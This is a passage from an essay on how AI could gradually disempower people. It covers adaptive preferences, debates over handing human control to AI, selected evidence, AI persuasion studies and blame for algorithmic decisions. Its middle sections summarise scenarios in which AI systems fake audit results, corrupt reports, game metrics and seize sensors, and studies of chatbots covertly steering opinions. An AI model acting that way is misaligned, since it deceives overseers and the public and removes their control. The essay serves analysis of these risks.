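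The speed with which complaints appeared is good evidence that people had not been content, but weaker evidence that power had changed what they wanted, since they may have had a hidden grievance against the company all along. An outsider could also see the smoke in Gary and the poverty in the valley, but Ruth's city has neither.

### Wants that shrink to fit

People can lower their wants without anyone manipulating them. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In Elster's account, adaptive preferences form without the person noticing, unlike those of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. Elster doubted Lukes's suggestion that rulers can easily plant such wants on purpose, since people often resign themselves without their rulers' help. This makes adaptive preferences more relevant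 to gradual disempowerment, in which there may be no ruler.

Elster also offered a way to distinguish adapting from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the countryside, and prefers the countryside wherever she is living, has probably learned something about herself. If she prefers whichever one she is living in, she is adapting to her circumstances. Ruth has tried both taxis and the bus, so her preference for taxis may be informed. A fair test of her attitude to the council would be to give residents real control again for some years, then ask whether they wanted to hand it back. Ruth has had only a weak form of such control, and her grandchildren may never have had any.

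In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for years. Men there could move up to better-paid work and women could not, and Jayamma seems to have regarded this as the way things were. Nussbaum also describes women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who were undernourished and lacked clean water, but felt no anger about it until a government program taught them to see it as a problem. She concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing, and proposed a list of things everyone should be able to do, including taking an effective part in the political choices that govern their lives. By that standard, Ruth lacks something important even if she eats well.

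### Who decides what people really want

Telling contented people that they have been wronged can be arrogant and has often been dangerous. Berlin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on this point, accepted that coercing a person for a good he is too blind to see might sometimes benefit him. He objected to the further claim that the person's true self wants it, so he isn't really being coerced, which allows anyone who makes the claim to ignore everything the actual person says.

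Lukes tried to avoid this by defining people's real interests as what they would choose if they were free of the power in question and able to decide for themselves. The definition is sensible, but someone still has to guess what people would choose. In Gary the guess was easy, since few people want to breathe soot. If Ruth's neighbors were fully informed and free to choose, some might demand control of the city, and others might gladly leave it to a system that runs the buses better than they could. Bartling's participants gave up money to keep control of their own decisions, so the wish for control is real, but its strength varied from person to person.

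We can apply Pettit's test without guessing what Ruth secretly wants, because it concerns who has power over her. But the test can't show why she should care. It is easier to establish that she is dominated than that her domination outweighs a new knee and a secure income, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that republicans still have to explain how freedom ranks against other goods. If her domination is a wrong, it would at least entitle her to know about her position and to have a working way out of it, but it would not give anyone the right to take away her assistant for her own good.

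### What subordinates know

James C. Scott thought scholars saw false contentment far too often because they believed what subordinates said in front of their superiors. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s, when combine harvesters were taking over work that poor families had done for wages. The poor knew what they had lost and whom to blame, but they were polite in front of rich farmers. They called the rich greedy among themselves, and some secretly damaged the machines.

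In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott extended the argument to slaves, serfs and low castes, and distinguished two versions of the idea he was attacking. In the thick version, which he rejected almost entirely, subordinates believe their position is just. In the thin version, under which he placed Gaventa's valley, they believe only that it is inevitable. Scott doubted this too, because serfs and slaves who had never known another order still imagined one, in songs and stories where lords served peasants or did not exist.

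This is a serious problem for Lukes, but Scott's subjects had good reason to be angry. Masters took their labor and humiliated them, and Scott explained their private talk partly as a response to that humiliation. His evidence shows that people who suffer usually know it, but the city's system is never rude to Ruth, and she has suffered nothing comparable.

Scott also allowed that subordinates might come to accept their position if they expected to hold power over others one day, or if their superiors isolated them completely and watched them constantly, so that they had nowhere to talk among themselves. Ruth's neighbors can still meet whenever they like, but several thousand of them used their own assistants to object to the bus cut, and each received a separate reply. They may never have learned how many others objected, so a milder kind of isolation could develop without anyone imposing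 it.

His stories of a world turned upside down are evidence against this. If serfs could imagine life without lords, Ruth's grandchildren could imagine a council that governs without software, even if nobody alive remembered one, but they would need some reason to want it.

### Rule by a benevolent AI

In the autumn of 2026, people close to the AI industry began arguing openly about whether humans should give up control on purpose. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation in San Francisco with an AI developer at a large laboratory who expected humans to permanently lose control to an AI that would, with luck, be kind. The developer considered this much better than everyone dying. Teslo calls the view that humanity should entrust its future to AI "handoverism". In the newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026) estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories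 holds some version of it. She had been in San Francisco for only a few weeks, and her figure is an impression, not a survey result.

The essayist Scott Alexander made the best-known case for the view in *Against Against Handover*, published that October. He distinguishes it from successionism, the idea that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth even at humans' expense. Parekh explains that under handover, humans still put their own interests first but conclude that AIs which share those interests would serve them best by being in control. Alexander describes five versions of handover and calls the last one "God". In a passage that Teslo quotes, he writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, they might simply ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

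The argument is strong because full alignment is such a demanding condition. A fully aligned AI would care about everything people care about, including their independence if they valued it, and might leave many decisions to them. There would also be no risk of it turning cruel, as a kind human master might, so anyone who thinks domination is wrong only because it leaves people insecure would have little left to object to. Teslo doubts that people could ever determine that an AI was benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have consented to it. People would live as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization that others direct, which she finds closer to dystopia than utopia. Pettit's reasoning supports her even if the AI is perfect, because people would still depend on the AI's preference for leaving them independent.

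A defender of handover could answer that people would have chosen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Pettit in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the key back tomorrow. A handover that people could reverse might be acceptable for the same reasons. A permanent one is more like selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought no principle of freedom could permit. It would also bind people not yet born.

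Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but argues that its critics have no workable alternative. He thinks the other plans he has seen for a world with superintelligent AI either involve something worse or would soon fail, and the only better option he knows of is not to build it. He notes that Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control through AI monitoring, admits that the present course would not achieve this. If Mowshowitz is right, people may have to choose between handover and not building superintelligent AI, and the example of the kindly master becomes an argument for not building it.

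Few leaders of AI companies defend handover in public. After Axios reported in November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to "surrender human free will". He said he had always called for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Mowshowitz found this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that nobody had voted to build machines that replace people. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers handover extremely unpopular with the public but mainstream within effective altruism, a movement influential in AI safety. If the public does reject handover, a laboratory that went ahead could not defend itself with Andrea's example, because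 nobody would have given it the key.

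## Whether people can see past selected evidence

Ruth knows that her new knee works because she walks on it, but she believes that the council considered her letter about the bus because the city's system told her so in a reply. If the company behind the system benefits from keeping her satisfied, that reply is selected evidence, even if every sentence in it is true.

People constantly see selected evidence, such as in advertisements and political speeches, and they discount much of it. The argument that the public would never resist a loss of control to AI holds only if people fail to do this for years.

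### What people can check for themselves

People can check some claims about their society against their own lives, but for others they depend on reports. Arturas Rozenas, a political scientist who studies Russian media, gave an example in *How autocrats use statistics*, an episode of the podcast Stats and Stories. Someone in a Russian province may not know whether there was a protest in St. Petersburg, Rozenas said, but does know that prices have gone up and that the neighbors can't find jobs.

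People can check some facts only in part. A shopper can see for herself that the price of bread has risen but still rely on the news to learn why.

If people stayed comfortable, they could learn of a loss of control almost only from what others told them. Control is the ability to change course, which nobody can observe until someone tries to use it. Ruth can see that the bus has stopped running and that the taxis are cheap, but not whether the council could have saved the route if it had wanted to, or what her morning briefing left out. Her attempt to change something proved little, because people also lose arguments with councils that are fully in charge. Thousands of residents might find a pattern if they pooled records of their refused requests, but the city's automated agencies hold most of those records.

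If Ruth couldn't afford her rent, she would have evidence that something was wrong. But as long as her dividend keeps up with prices, the facts she can check give her reason to think things are going well.

### When every indicator looks good

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who wrote of a "slow-rolling catastrophe", describes in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* how a society could produce misleadingly good news about itself without anyone setting out to deceive it. This could happen because some goals are easier to measure than others. Counting reported crimes is easier than knowing how much crime there is, and adding up someone's wealth on paper is easier than telling how much control she has over resources.

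AI systems get better by trial and error, which works only for results that somebody can measure. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime will at first mostly prevent crime, but later it may improve the figures further by suppressing complaints and giving people a false sense of security. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money influences the world. People fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures, until the system becomes too complex for them to follow. Christiano writes that "appear to be prosperous" would itself be one of the goals the system pursued, so a visitor who judged the society by its wealth might be misled.

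He doesn't expect everyone to be fooled. Many people would vaguely sense that something had gone wrong, and populist movements might demand reform, though mostly of the wrong things. Educated elites would be unsure whether the situation was good or bad, since people really would be getting richer for a time. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, this public would have general discontent without a grievance.

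Christiano's 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, describes a society that takes deception seriously and still loses control to AI. AI systems design factories, manage investments and plan for war. People can no longer follow the systems' reasoning, so they judge them by results. Some systems cheat early on. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted messages from the city make everything look fine.

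In this scenario, people respond sensibly by penalizing any system whose fraud comes to light later, auditing the auditors and installing so many cameras that nobody could tamper with them all. The systems learn to avoid anything that might look suspicious, and people are "healthier and happier in every way they can measure". But machines now build and maintain the cameras, and only another machine can tell whether a factory makes household goods or weapons. In the end, the systems seize the sensors and data centers and supply themselves with "images of optimal news forever". By then the people are dead or powerless, and there was no sign of a problem in any report.

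For a time, warnings from this society's watchdogs lead to real reforms. But an AI system trained to find frightening stories can always find one, and people eventually can't tell the real dangers from the false ones. Some automated auditors always report that there is no problem, while others, trained to be more skeptical, always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand.

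Christiano assumed in this scenario that society would handle AI more competently than he expected and that the outcome would be worse than he expected, so it wasn't a forecast. He also described a messier alternative, in which AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft long before anyone has built such elaborate monitoring. The public would notice that. People would therefore never see bad news only if AI systems were unusually good at avoiding visible failures, perhaps because people had been unusually good at punishing such failures.

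### What a reassuring report is worth

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that people have lost control of her city. Her briefing then reports that all is well. If people are still in control, she would expect to read this 95% of the time. If they have lost control, she thinks something would probably leak out, so she would expect to read it only 30% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that control is lost (L) after a report that all is well (W):

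P(L | W) = P(W | L) × P(L) / [P(W | L) × P(L) + P(W | not L) × P(not L)]

= 0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 7%

The report has reassured her a good deal. Her neighbor Sam also starts at 20%, but he knows that the company behind the briefing chooses what goes into it. He expects to read that all is well 95% of the time whether people are in control or not. For him the calculation is

0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 20%

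so he learns nothing from the report. A third neighbor, Ana, isn't sure whether to think like Ruth or like Sam and gives each view an even chance. The table shows what happens if all three keep reading good reports, each based on a fresh look at the city.

| Reader | Before | After one report | After three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who trusts the briefing | 20% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Ana, who is unsure about it | 20% | 14% | 11% |
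| Sam, who knows it is selected | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Ana's estimate never falls below 11%, however many good reports she reads. Each report makes her a little less worried about the city but a little more suspicious of the briefing, since a selective source would produce constant good news. *How State-controlled Media Shapes Public Opinion?*, by Rozenas, Stukal and Syunyaev, uses a model of this kind, in which people who hear a claim from state media revise their opinions of the claim and the source together.

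Sam sees through the briefing completely, but he is no closer to knowing whether people have lost control. Even if they have, he is still only 20% sure of it, which is reason to be uneasy but hardly enough to accuse anyone. Christiano's skeptical auditors are useless for the same reason as the briefing. They report a problem whether or not there is one, so their warnings shouldn't change anyone's mind.

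To learn more, Sam needs evidence that the company can't choose for him. Rozenas gives the example of China, where outsiders doubted the official growth figures. Researchers compared the figures with the country's brightness at night, which satellites can measure without the government's help, and found signs of political distortion. Residents of Ruth's city could ask the council to run the buses for a week without the system. Suppose a council in control would fail this test 10% of the time, and one that had lost control would fail it 80% of the time. If the council failed, Sam's estimate of the chance that it had lost control would rise from 20% to 67%.

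Real people don't calculate like this, and many never ask who chose their news. Researchers have learned more about how people respond to selected news by studying countries where the government controls television.

### News under authoritarian governments

Rozenas and his colleague Denis Stukal examined more than 300,000 news reports from 17 years of Channel One, a Russian state television channel. The channel reported bad economic news but mostly attributed it to outside forces, such as the world economy or the United States. It attributed about a quarter of good economic news to President Vladimir Putin and almost none of the bad news. Rozenas and Stukal had expected to find that the channel censored bad economic news, but they found essentially no evidence of it.

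Rozenas thinks the channel did not suppress economic news because viewers could check it. Shoppers, for example, can see for themselves whether prices have risen. The same media did suppress news of protests and official corruption, which most viewers could not check. If AI systems selected the news in a similar way, Ruth would hear about rising rents but not about a council that could no longer overrule its software.

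Russians did use evidence they could check for themselves. Rosenfeld (2018), in *The Popularity Costs of Economic Crisis under Electoral Authoritarianism*, analyzed two surveys of more than 67,000 people in 68 regions during the financial crisis of 2008–9, when Russia's economy shrank by 7.6%. State television tried to shift the blame onto the global financial system. But people in regions with worse conditions judged the economy more harshly, and those who did were less likely to support the ruling party, United Russia. At the start of the crisis, 46% of Russians said that media coverage of the economy was not objective. People who distrusted the coverage relied more on what they could see around them.

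These suspicious Russians did better than Sam because they could discount what they saw on television and look at how many factories had closed. A resident who distrusted her briefing about who controls the city would have much less other evidence to use.

People don't always blame the person in charge, even for a harm they can check for themselves. Volkov (2016) reported that four out of five Russians believed their country was in an economic crisis, and one in five had given up some foods because of the cost. Putin's approval rating was 82%, while only half approved of the government as a whole. *When the party's over* (2019) describes a survey experiment in which Russians blamed economic hardship only on the government and the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Television coverage may have helped protect Putin, but it can't explain the gap alone, because Russia's annexation of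 Crimea in 2014 was also very popular.

Conspicuous bias can persuade people too. In 2014, during its conflict with Russia, Ukraine banned Russian channels from cable television. Some Ukrainians near the border could still pick up a signal from Russia, depending on the hills between them and the transmitter. Because the terrain had nothing to do with their politics, Rozenas and his colleagues could fairly compare people who got the signal with people who didn't. They found that those who got the signal and watched Russian television were more likely to vote for pro-Russian parties, at a time when its coverage of Ukraine had turned sharply negative.

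### Whether people look for other sources

Ruth could read other newspapers, but an experiment in China suggests that few people would. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software to bypass the government's internet controls. They followed about 1,800 students over 18 months. Nearly half of those who received the software never activated it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

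For several months, Chen and Yang also paid some students for correct answers to quizzes about stories on the Chinese-language website of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned about events that the government had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. Evidently they had gone without this information because they did not realize what they were missing, rather than because they disliked it.

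Students at elite universities may be more open to foreign news than most people, and they could tell from the censorship that somebody was hiding something. Ruth has no such obvious sign, so she would have to suspect a briefing that works well and in which nobody has ever found a lie, and search for news that she doesn't know exists. But brief encouragement was enough to change the students' habits for good, so a school course or a public broadcaster might do the same in Ruth's city.

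Adding an independent news source can affect people differently depending on where they already get their news. Researchers paid for an advertising campaign for an independent television channel in an autocracy, according to the University of Bremen's *New working paper on the effect of independent media in an autocracy*. Among people who relied mainly on government television, the channel lowered support for the state throughout the group. Among people who got their news mainly from social media and the internet, it increased polarization. People who have only one source may therefore learn the most from a second, if it reaches them.

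People are also hard to fool when they hear both sides. In *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, Bor and Mazepus (2026) showed 3,008 Americans a mock news article just before the 2024 presidential election. In the article, a state's ruling party had passed a law allowing an official to order new elections if she found evidence of wrongdoing. In some versions the party said it had a mandate from the majority, or that the other party was planning fraud, and in others it declined to comment. On a scale from 0 to 1, these justifications raised support for the law by at most 0.01, while support was 0.10 higher when people's own party had passed it.

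The pair then showed 2,000 Poles a similar article about a government taking over public television, and made inattentive readers reread it. The justifications still raised support by only 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.20 for party loyalty. People seem to ignore a politician's excuses fairly reliably. But every version of the article also quoted an opposing politician and an independent organization that criticized the plan, and a selected briefing would leave those critics out. Inattention also partly explains the Americans' resistance, since only 59% could correctly say afterwards how the party had justified the law. Readers that inattentive would probably be just as likely to miss a warning about AI.

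### How well AI persuades people

Unlike television, which sends everyone the same message, a chatbot can answer each person's doubts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by having people in the United Kingdom exchange text messages with a persuader about a policy. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted their ratings, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

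| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and prepared for weeks. The AI's advantage came largely from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

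Participants were nearly as likely to suspect an honest persuader of lying as a dishonest one. The correlation between the share of false claims and the sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants also felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones. True claims persuaded people about as well as false ones, which matters more for Ruth because it means a company could change her mind without telling her anything false.

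When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An assistant that people talk to every day could renew its effect. But these participants were paid to discuss politics for a median of 14 minutes, which few people do with a chatbot in ordinary life.

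### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied ordinary use directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that could search the web, write code and create a daily news digest, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month. The researchers then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. If a supporter asked about household budgets, for example, the chatbot might mention a drawback of basic income in passing. Other users had an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

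| Type of persuasion | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was so small that the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, although the researchers did detect an effect on an index of three questions. Even if every eight weeks added another 0.034, the total after a year would be about 0.22, less than the effect of a single open conversation. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing.

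The effect was small largely because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because dividing the average effect by the 51-point increase in the share of people who saw the intended argument gives about 0.07 for each person reached, still far below 0.36. A few sentences in an answer about something else apparently persuade much less than a long discussion.

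Users also noticed the persuasion a little. On a five-point scale, users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than users of the unmodified chatbot rated theirs. They were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people effectively without being noticed. But differences this small can be detected only by comparing hundreds of users with a control group, which a single user can't do.

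The study is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily talk a population out of its political views through hints. It is weaker evidence about Ruth's briefing, which selects her news every morning without waiting for her to mention politics. The experimental chatbot also had a daily digest, but the researchers gave every group the same lead story, so they didn't test the effect of a slanted digest. They also told the chatbot to insert arguments, not to leave facts out, and an omission is harder to suspect because there is no sentence for the user to question.

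Velez and colleagues chose basic income for their study because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and they added features that steered users toward economic topics. They would expect smaller effects on an issue that people care about more. But the instructions were mild, the researchers didn't train the model to persuade, and users knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A determined company could do more to persuade users, but at a greater risk of being noticed.

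### Writing with a biased assistant

Ruth's assistant also writes for her. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student, asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text biased toward one answer. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as those writing alone to agree with the assistant in their paragraph, and more likely to say afterwards that they shared its opinion.

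In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, replaying their writing sessions to prompt their memories, and analyzed records of 1,291 sessions. The assistant offered text whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. Many writers were still thinking at that point, so they began judging the suggestion instead of searching for their own ideas. Topics in the suggestions tended to turn up in the essays, even in the parts people typed themselves.

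The writers didn't notice the influence and felt fully in control, because they could reject or edit anything. They did choose, but mostly among ideas the assistant had brought up, so people's sense of control is a poor guide to how much they have been influenced.

Experiments published in March 2026 extended the finding to political issues such as the death penalty. People who saw biased AI suggestions while answering a survey moved toward the position the suggestions favored, even if they used none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. They tended not to think the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after the task made no difference.

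This seems to contradict the results on covert persuasion, but in those experiments the researchers told the writers what to write about and measured their opinions soon afterwards. When Velez and colleagues also assigned a topic, paying users to discuss social media with a biased chatbot, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Bias matters more when people are already thinking about the subject, as Ruth was when she objected to the bus cut.

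People who know about a distortion may still accept it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which writers had used AI thought those writers were more opinionated and more competent. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions, users accepted the models' text less often. If Ruth learned that her assistant had made her sound keener on taxis than she is, she might well send the letter anyway because it was a better letter.

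### Rival systems and shared biases

Ruth might do better if she consulted several AI systems. Suppose three systems err independently, and each would report a problem 70% of the time if people had lost control and 5% of the time if they had not. If two report no problem and the third reports one, her estimate of the chance that people have lost control rises from 20% to 26%. The one warning outweighs both reassurances because a false alarm is much rarer than a missed problem.

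The calculation depends on the systems being independent. If all three always gave the same answer, three good reports would count as one, and her estimate should fall to 7%, not 0.8%. If they all reported good news whatever happened, it should stay at 20%. She would see three matching reports in every case, so she can't tell from their agreement alone which case she is in.

AI models may share biases. Bhat and colleagues note that language models often reflect the values in their training data, particularly dominant American ones, and that future models will probably learn from text that people wrote with AI. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a biased model could shift a whole country's position on a policy if a large part of the population used it. Hackenburg and colleagues write that competition between political campaigns wouldn't solve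 this, because the companies that supply AI to both sides could decide which positions their systems will argue for.

Competition between AI companies would help people notice selected evidence on some subjects more than others. If one company's assistant favored a political party, a competitor could expose the bias and win over its customers. But every company that sells AI has some interest in people believing that AI is under control, so their assistants might all favor evidence for that belief, even if the companies never agreed to do so.

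Outside auditors could catch some of this. Velez and colleagues point out that a covertly persuasive chatbot has to put its arguments into words, so auditors who regularly sent it the same questions could detect a change. Auditors would have a harder time with personal briefings, which differ from one reader to the next, and with missing news, which they could spot only if they already knew what had happened. A company could also offer an assistant designed to report bad news about AI. Some customers would want one, but nearly half of the students in Beijing never switched on the free software that would have shown them what their government was hiding.

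## Whom people blame when a machine decides

Suppose Ruth is angry to learn that the city's system gave no weight to her letter about the bus. She could blame the company that sold the system, the council that bought it, the clerk at the council's front desk, or the software itself. Her choice matters because a grievance requires somebody at fault who could put things right. If she blames only the software, she has nobody to make demands of. If she blames the clerk, the council could discipline him and keep the system.

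### Discrimination by an algorithm

Amazon once built software to screen job applicants, then scrapped it because it penalized résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Bigman, Wilson and colleagues drew on this case for eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the main experiment, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because of how it screened applications. Some read that a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings, and others that an algorithm had. On a 0–100 scale, outrage averaged 73.4 when the specialist had discriminated and 61.1 when the algorithm had (*d* = 0.42).

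Among the first 240 participants, the difference could have been due to chance, so the researchers recruited several hundred more. Adding participants after seeing the results can produce false positives, but five further experiments on sex, race and age discrimination found the same pattern. Their effects ranged from 0.26 in the largest sample, 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, to 0.80 in a sample of only 122, so the true effect is probably toward the lower end.

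Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist. Bigman and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the 12.3-point difference in outrage into a part linked to perceived prejudice and a remainder:

total difference = part linked to perceived prejudice + remainder

−12.3 = −13.1 + 0.8

Perceived prejudice accounted for the difference, and anything left over could easily be chance. But this kind of model can't show whether the perceived prejudice or the outrage came first, because people who are already outraged may assume worse motives. So in another experiment, the researchers told some participants about the people who had made the algorithm. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage at the algorithm averaged 5.52 when participants knew nothing about its makers, 4.96 when the makers treated women well, and 5.83 when they were notoriously sexist. Outrage at a human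 who discriminated averaged 5.85. Participants who knew the programmers were sexist were about as angry at the algorithm as participants were at a person, although some of that anger may have been at the programmers' company.

People's views of the employer followed a different pattern. The table combines two of the studies, and only men took part in the one on liability.

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Human specialist | Algorithm |
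|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the company for its screening method alone | 11.4 | 23.6 |
| Outrage at the company after news of the discrimination | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 66.6 | 49.1 |

News of the discrimination raised outrage by 49 points when a person was responsible and by 41 points when an algorithm was. But people already disliked the use of an algorithm before they heard the news, so they ended up no less angry at the company. They did consider the company less liable when an algorithm was responsible. That may have been a fair reading of the law, because the researchers had told them that the lawsuit required proof of intent.

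Among 155 technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew a lot about AI were clearly less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than by a person's. Those who said they knew little reacted the same way to both. If this holds more widely, teaching people about AI would not by itself make them more likely to object to it.

Later results disagree about how people see a machine's motives. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. The cause proposed in the first paper, which Bigman also worked on, is therefore less certain than that paper suggests.

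*Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found a weaker reaction to AI in China. It compared people's reactions to AI and human decision-makers who discriminated by education, age or sex, measuring moral judgments, emotions and behavioral responses separately. Reactions to the AI were about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations weaker.

| Type of discrimination | Judgment: human minus AI | Emotion: human minus AI | Behavior: human minus AI |
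|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.61 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Age | 0.45 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| Sex | 0.44 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

People condemned the AI's decision only slightly less than the human's, but the gap in their emotions and behavior was about twice as large. Someone could therefore agree that an automated decision was wrong and still do little about it. Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker reaction to people seeing an AI as less able to act and feel. They strengthened the reaction by making the AI seem more human and adjusting what people expected of it.

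Most of this research concerns bystanders judging an obvious wrong. Bigman and colleagues did not test people who had suffered discrimination themselves, and Ruth might be angrier about her own letter than a stranger would be. However, sexism in hiring is a familiar offense with a familiar motive. A system that slowly takes over a council's decisions resembles no well-known crime, and Ruth would struggle to identify a motive.

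### The nearest person

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking when the car was driving itself. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over if necessary, was streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

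The driver was at fault, but she was also the only person in the car, doing a job in which almost nothing happened for hours. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even one she had little control over, and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

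People blame the machine more than the human in some experiments and less in others. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites two earlier experiments on driving. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less when it shared a car with a human driver and both made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested.

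*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites another experiment, in which people read about real AI failures. When the description included a moral violation, they thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they did not think worse of the organization, programmers or users behind it. An AI cannot pay compensation or resign, so blaming only the AI puts little pressure on anyone.

### Many hands

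The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one official responsible for a decision to which many contributed. In Ruth's case, everyone involved might have a truthful defence. The software company could say that the council chose the system's goals, and the council could say that the analysis showed the route to be poor value. The national ministry that cut the transport budget never mentioned buses, and the consultants who recommended the system left years ago.

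Suppose Ruth assigns 30% of the responsibility for the decision to the company, 25% to the council, 20% to the ministry, 15% to the consultants and 10% to neighbors who stopped taking the bus. If she complains only to someone she considers at least half responsible, she will complain to nobody, even though she has assigned all of the responsibility.

In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged the human user less harshly when the researchers added a developer to the story, but their judgments of the AI hardly changed. They seem to have divided blame among the humans and judged the AI separately. They also held developers responsible even when the AI played a leading part, and judged a developer about the same whether it had ignored safety tests for profit or never run any.

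Knowing why a system did something wrong can direct blame toward people. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) gave some participants a discriminatory reason for an AI's decision, which increased blame for the developer and the user but not for the AI. The courteous explanation Ruth received about her bus route gave her no reason to suspect anyone.

People may still blame a public body that delegates decisions to software. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by a public organization. Participants held the organization just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated as when a person had, though the Dutch may be unusually alert to this after a national scandal over childcare benefits. However, participants held the organization less responsible when it had bought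 the algorithm than when it had built its own. Ruth's council bought its system, so her neighbors might blame it less than if its own staff had written the software.

Chatbot users also divide blame. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) considered examples of manipulative chatbot behavior. In a scenario where a chatbot concealed its reasoning, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Some thought companies used disclaimers, such as warnings that answers may be wrong, to deflect blame. People may therefore blame a company more if it tries too obviously to avoid responsibility.

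### Blaming trade and immigrants for automation

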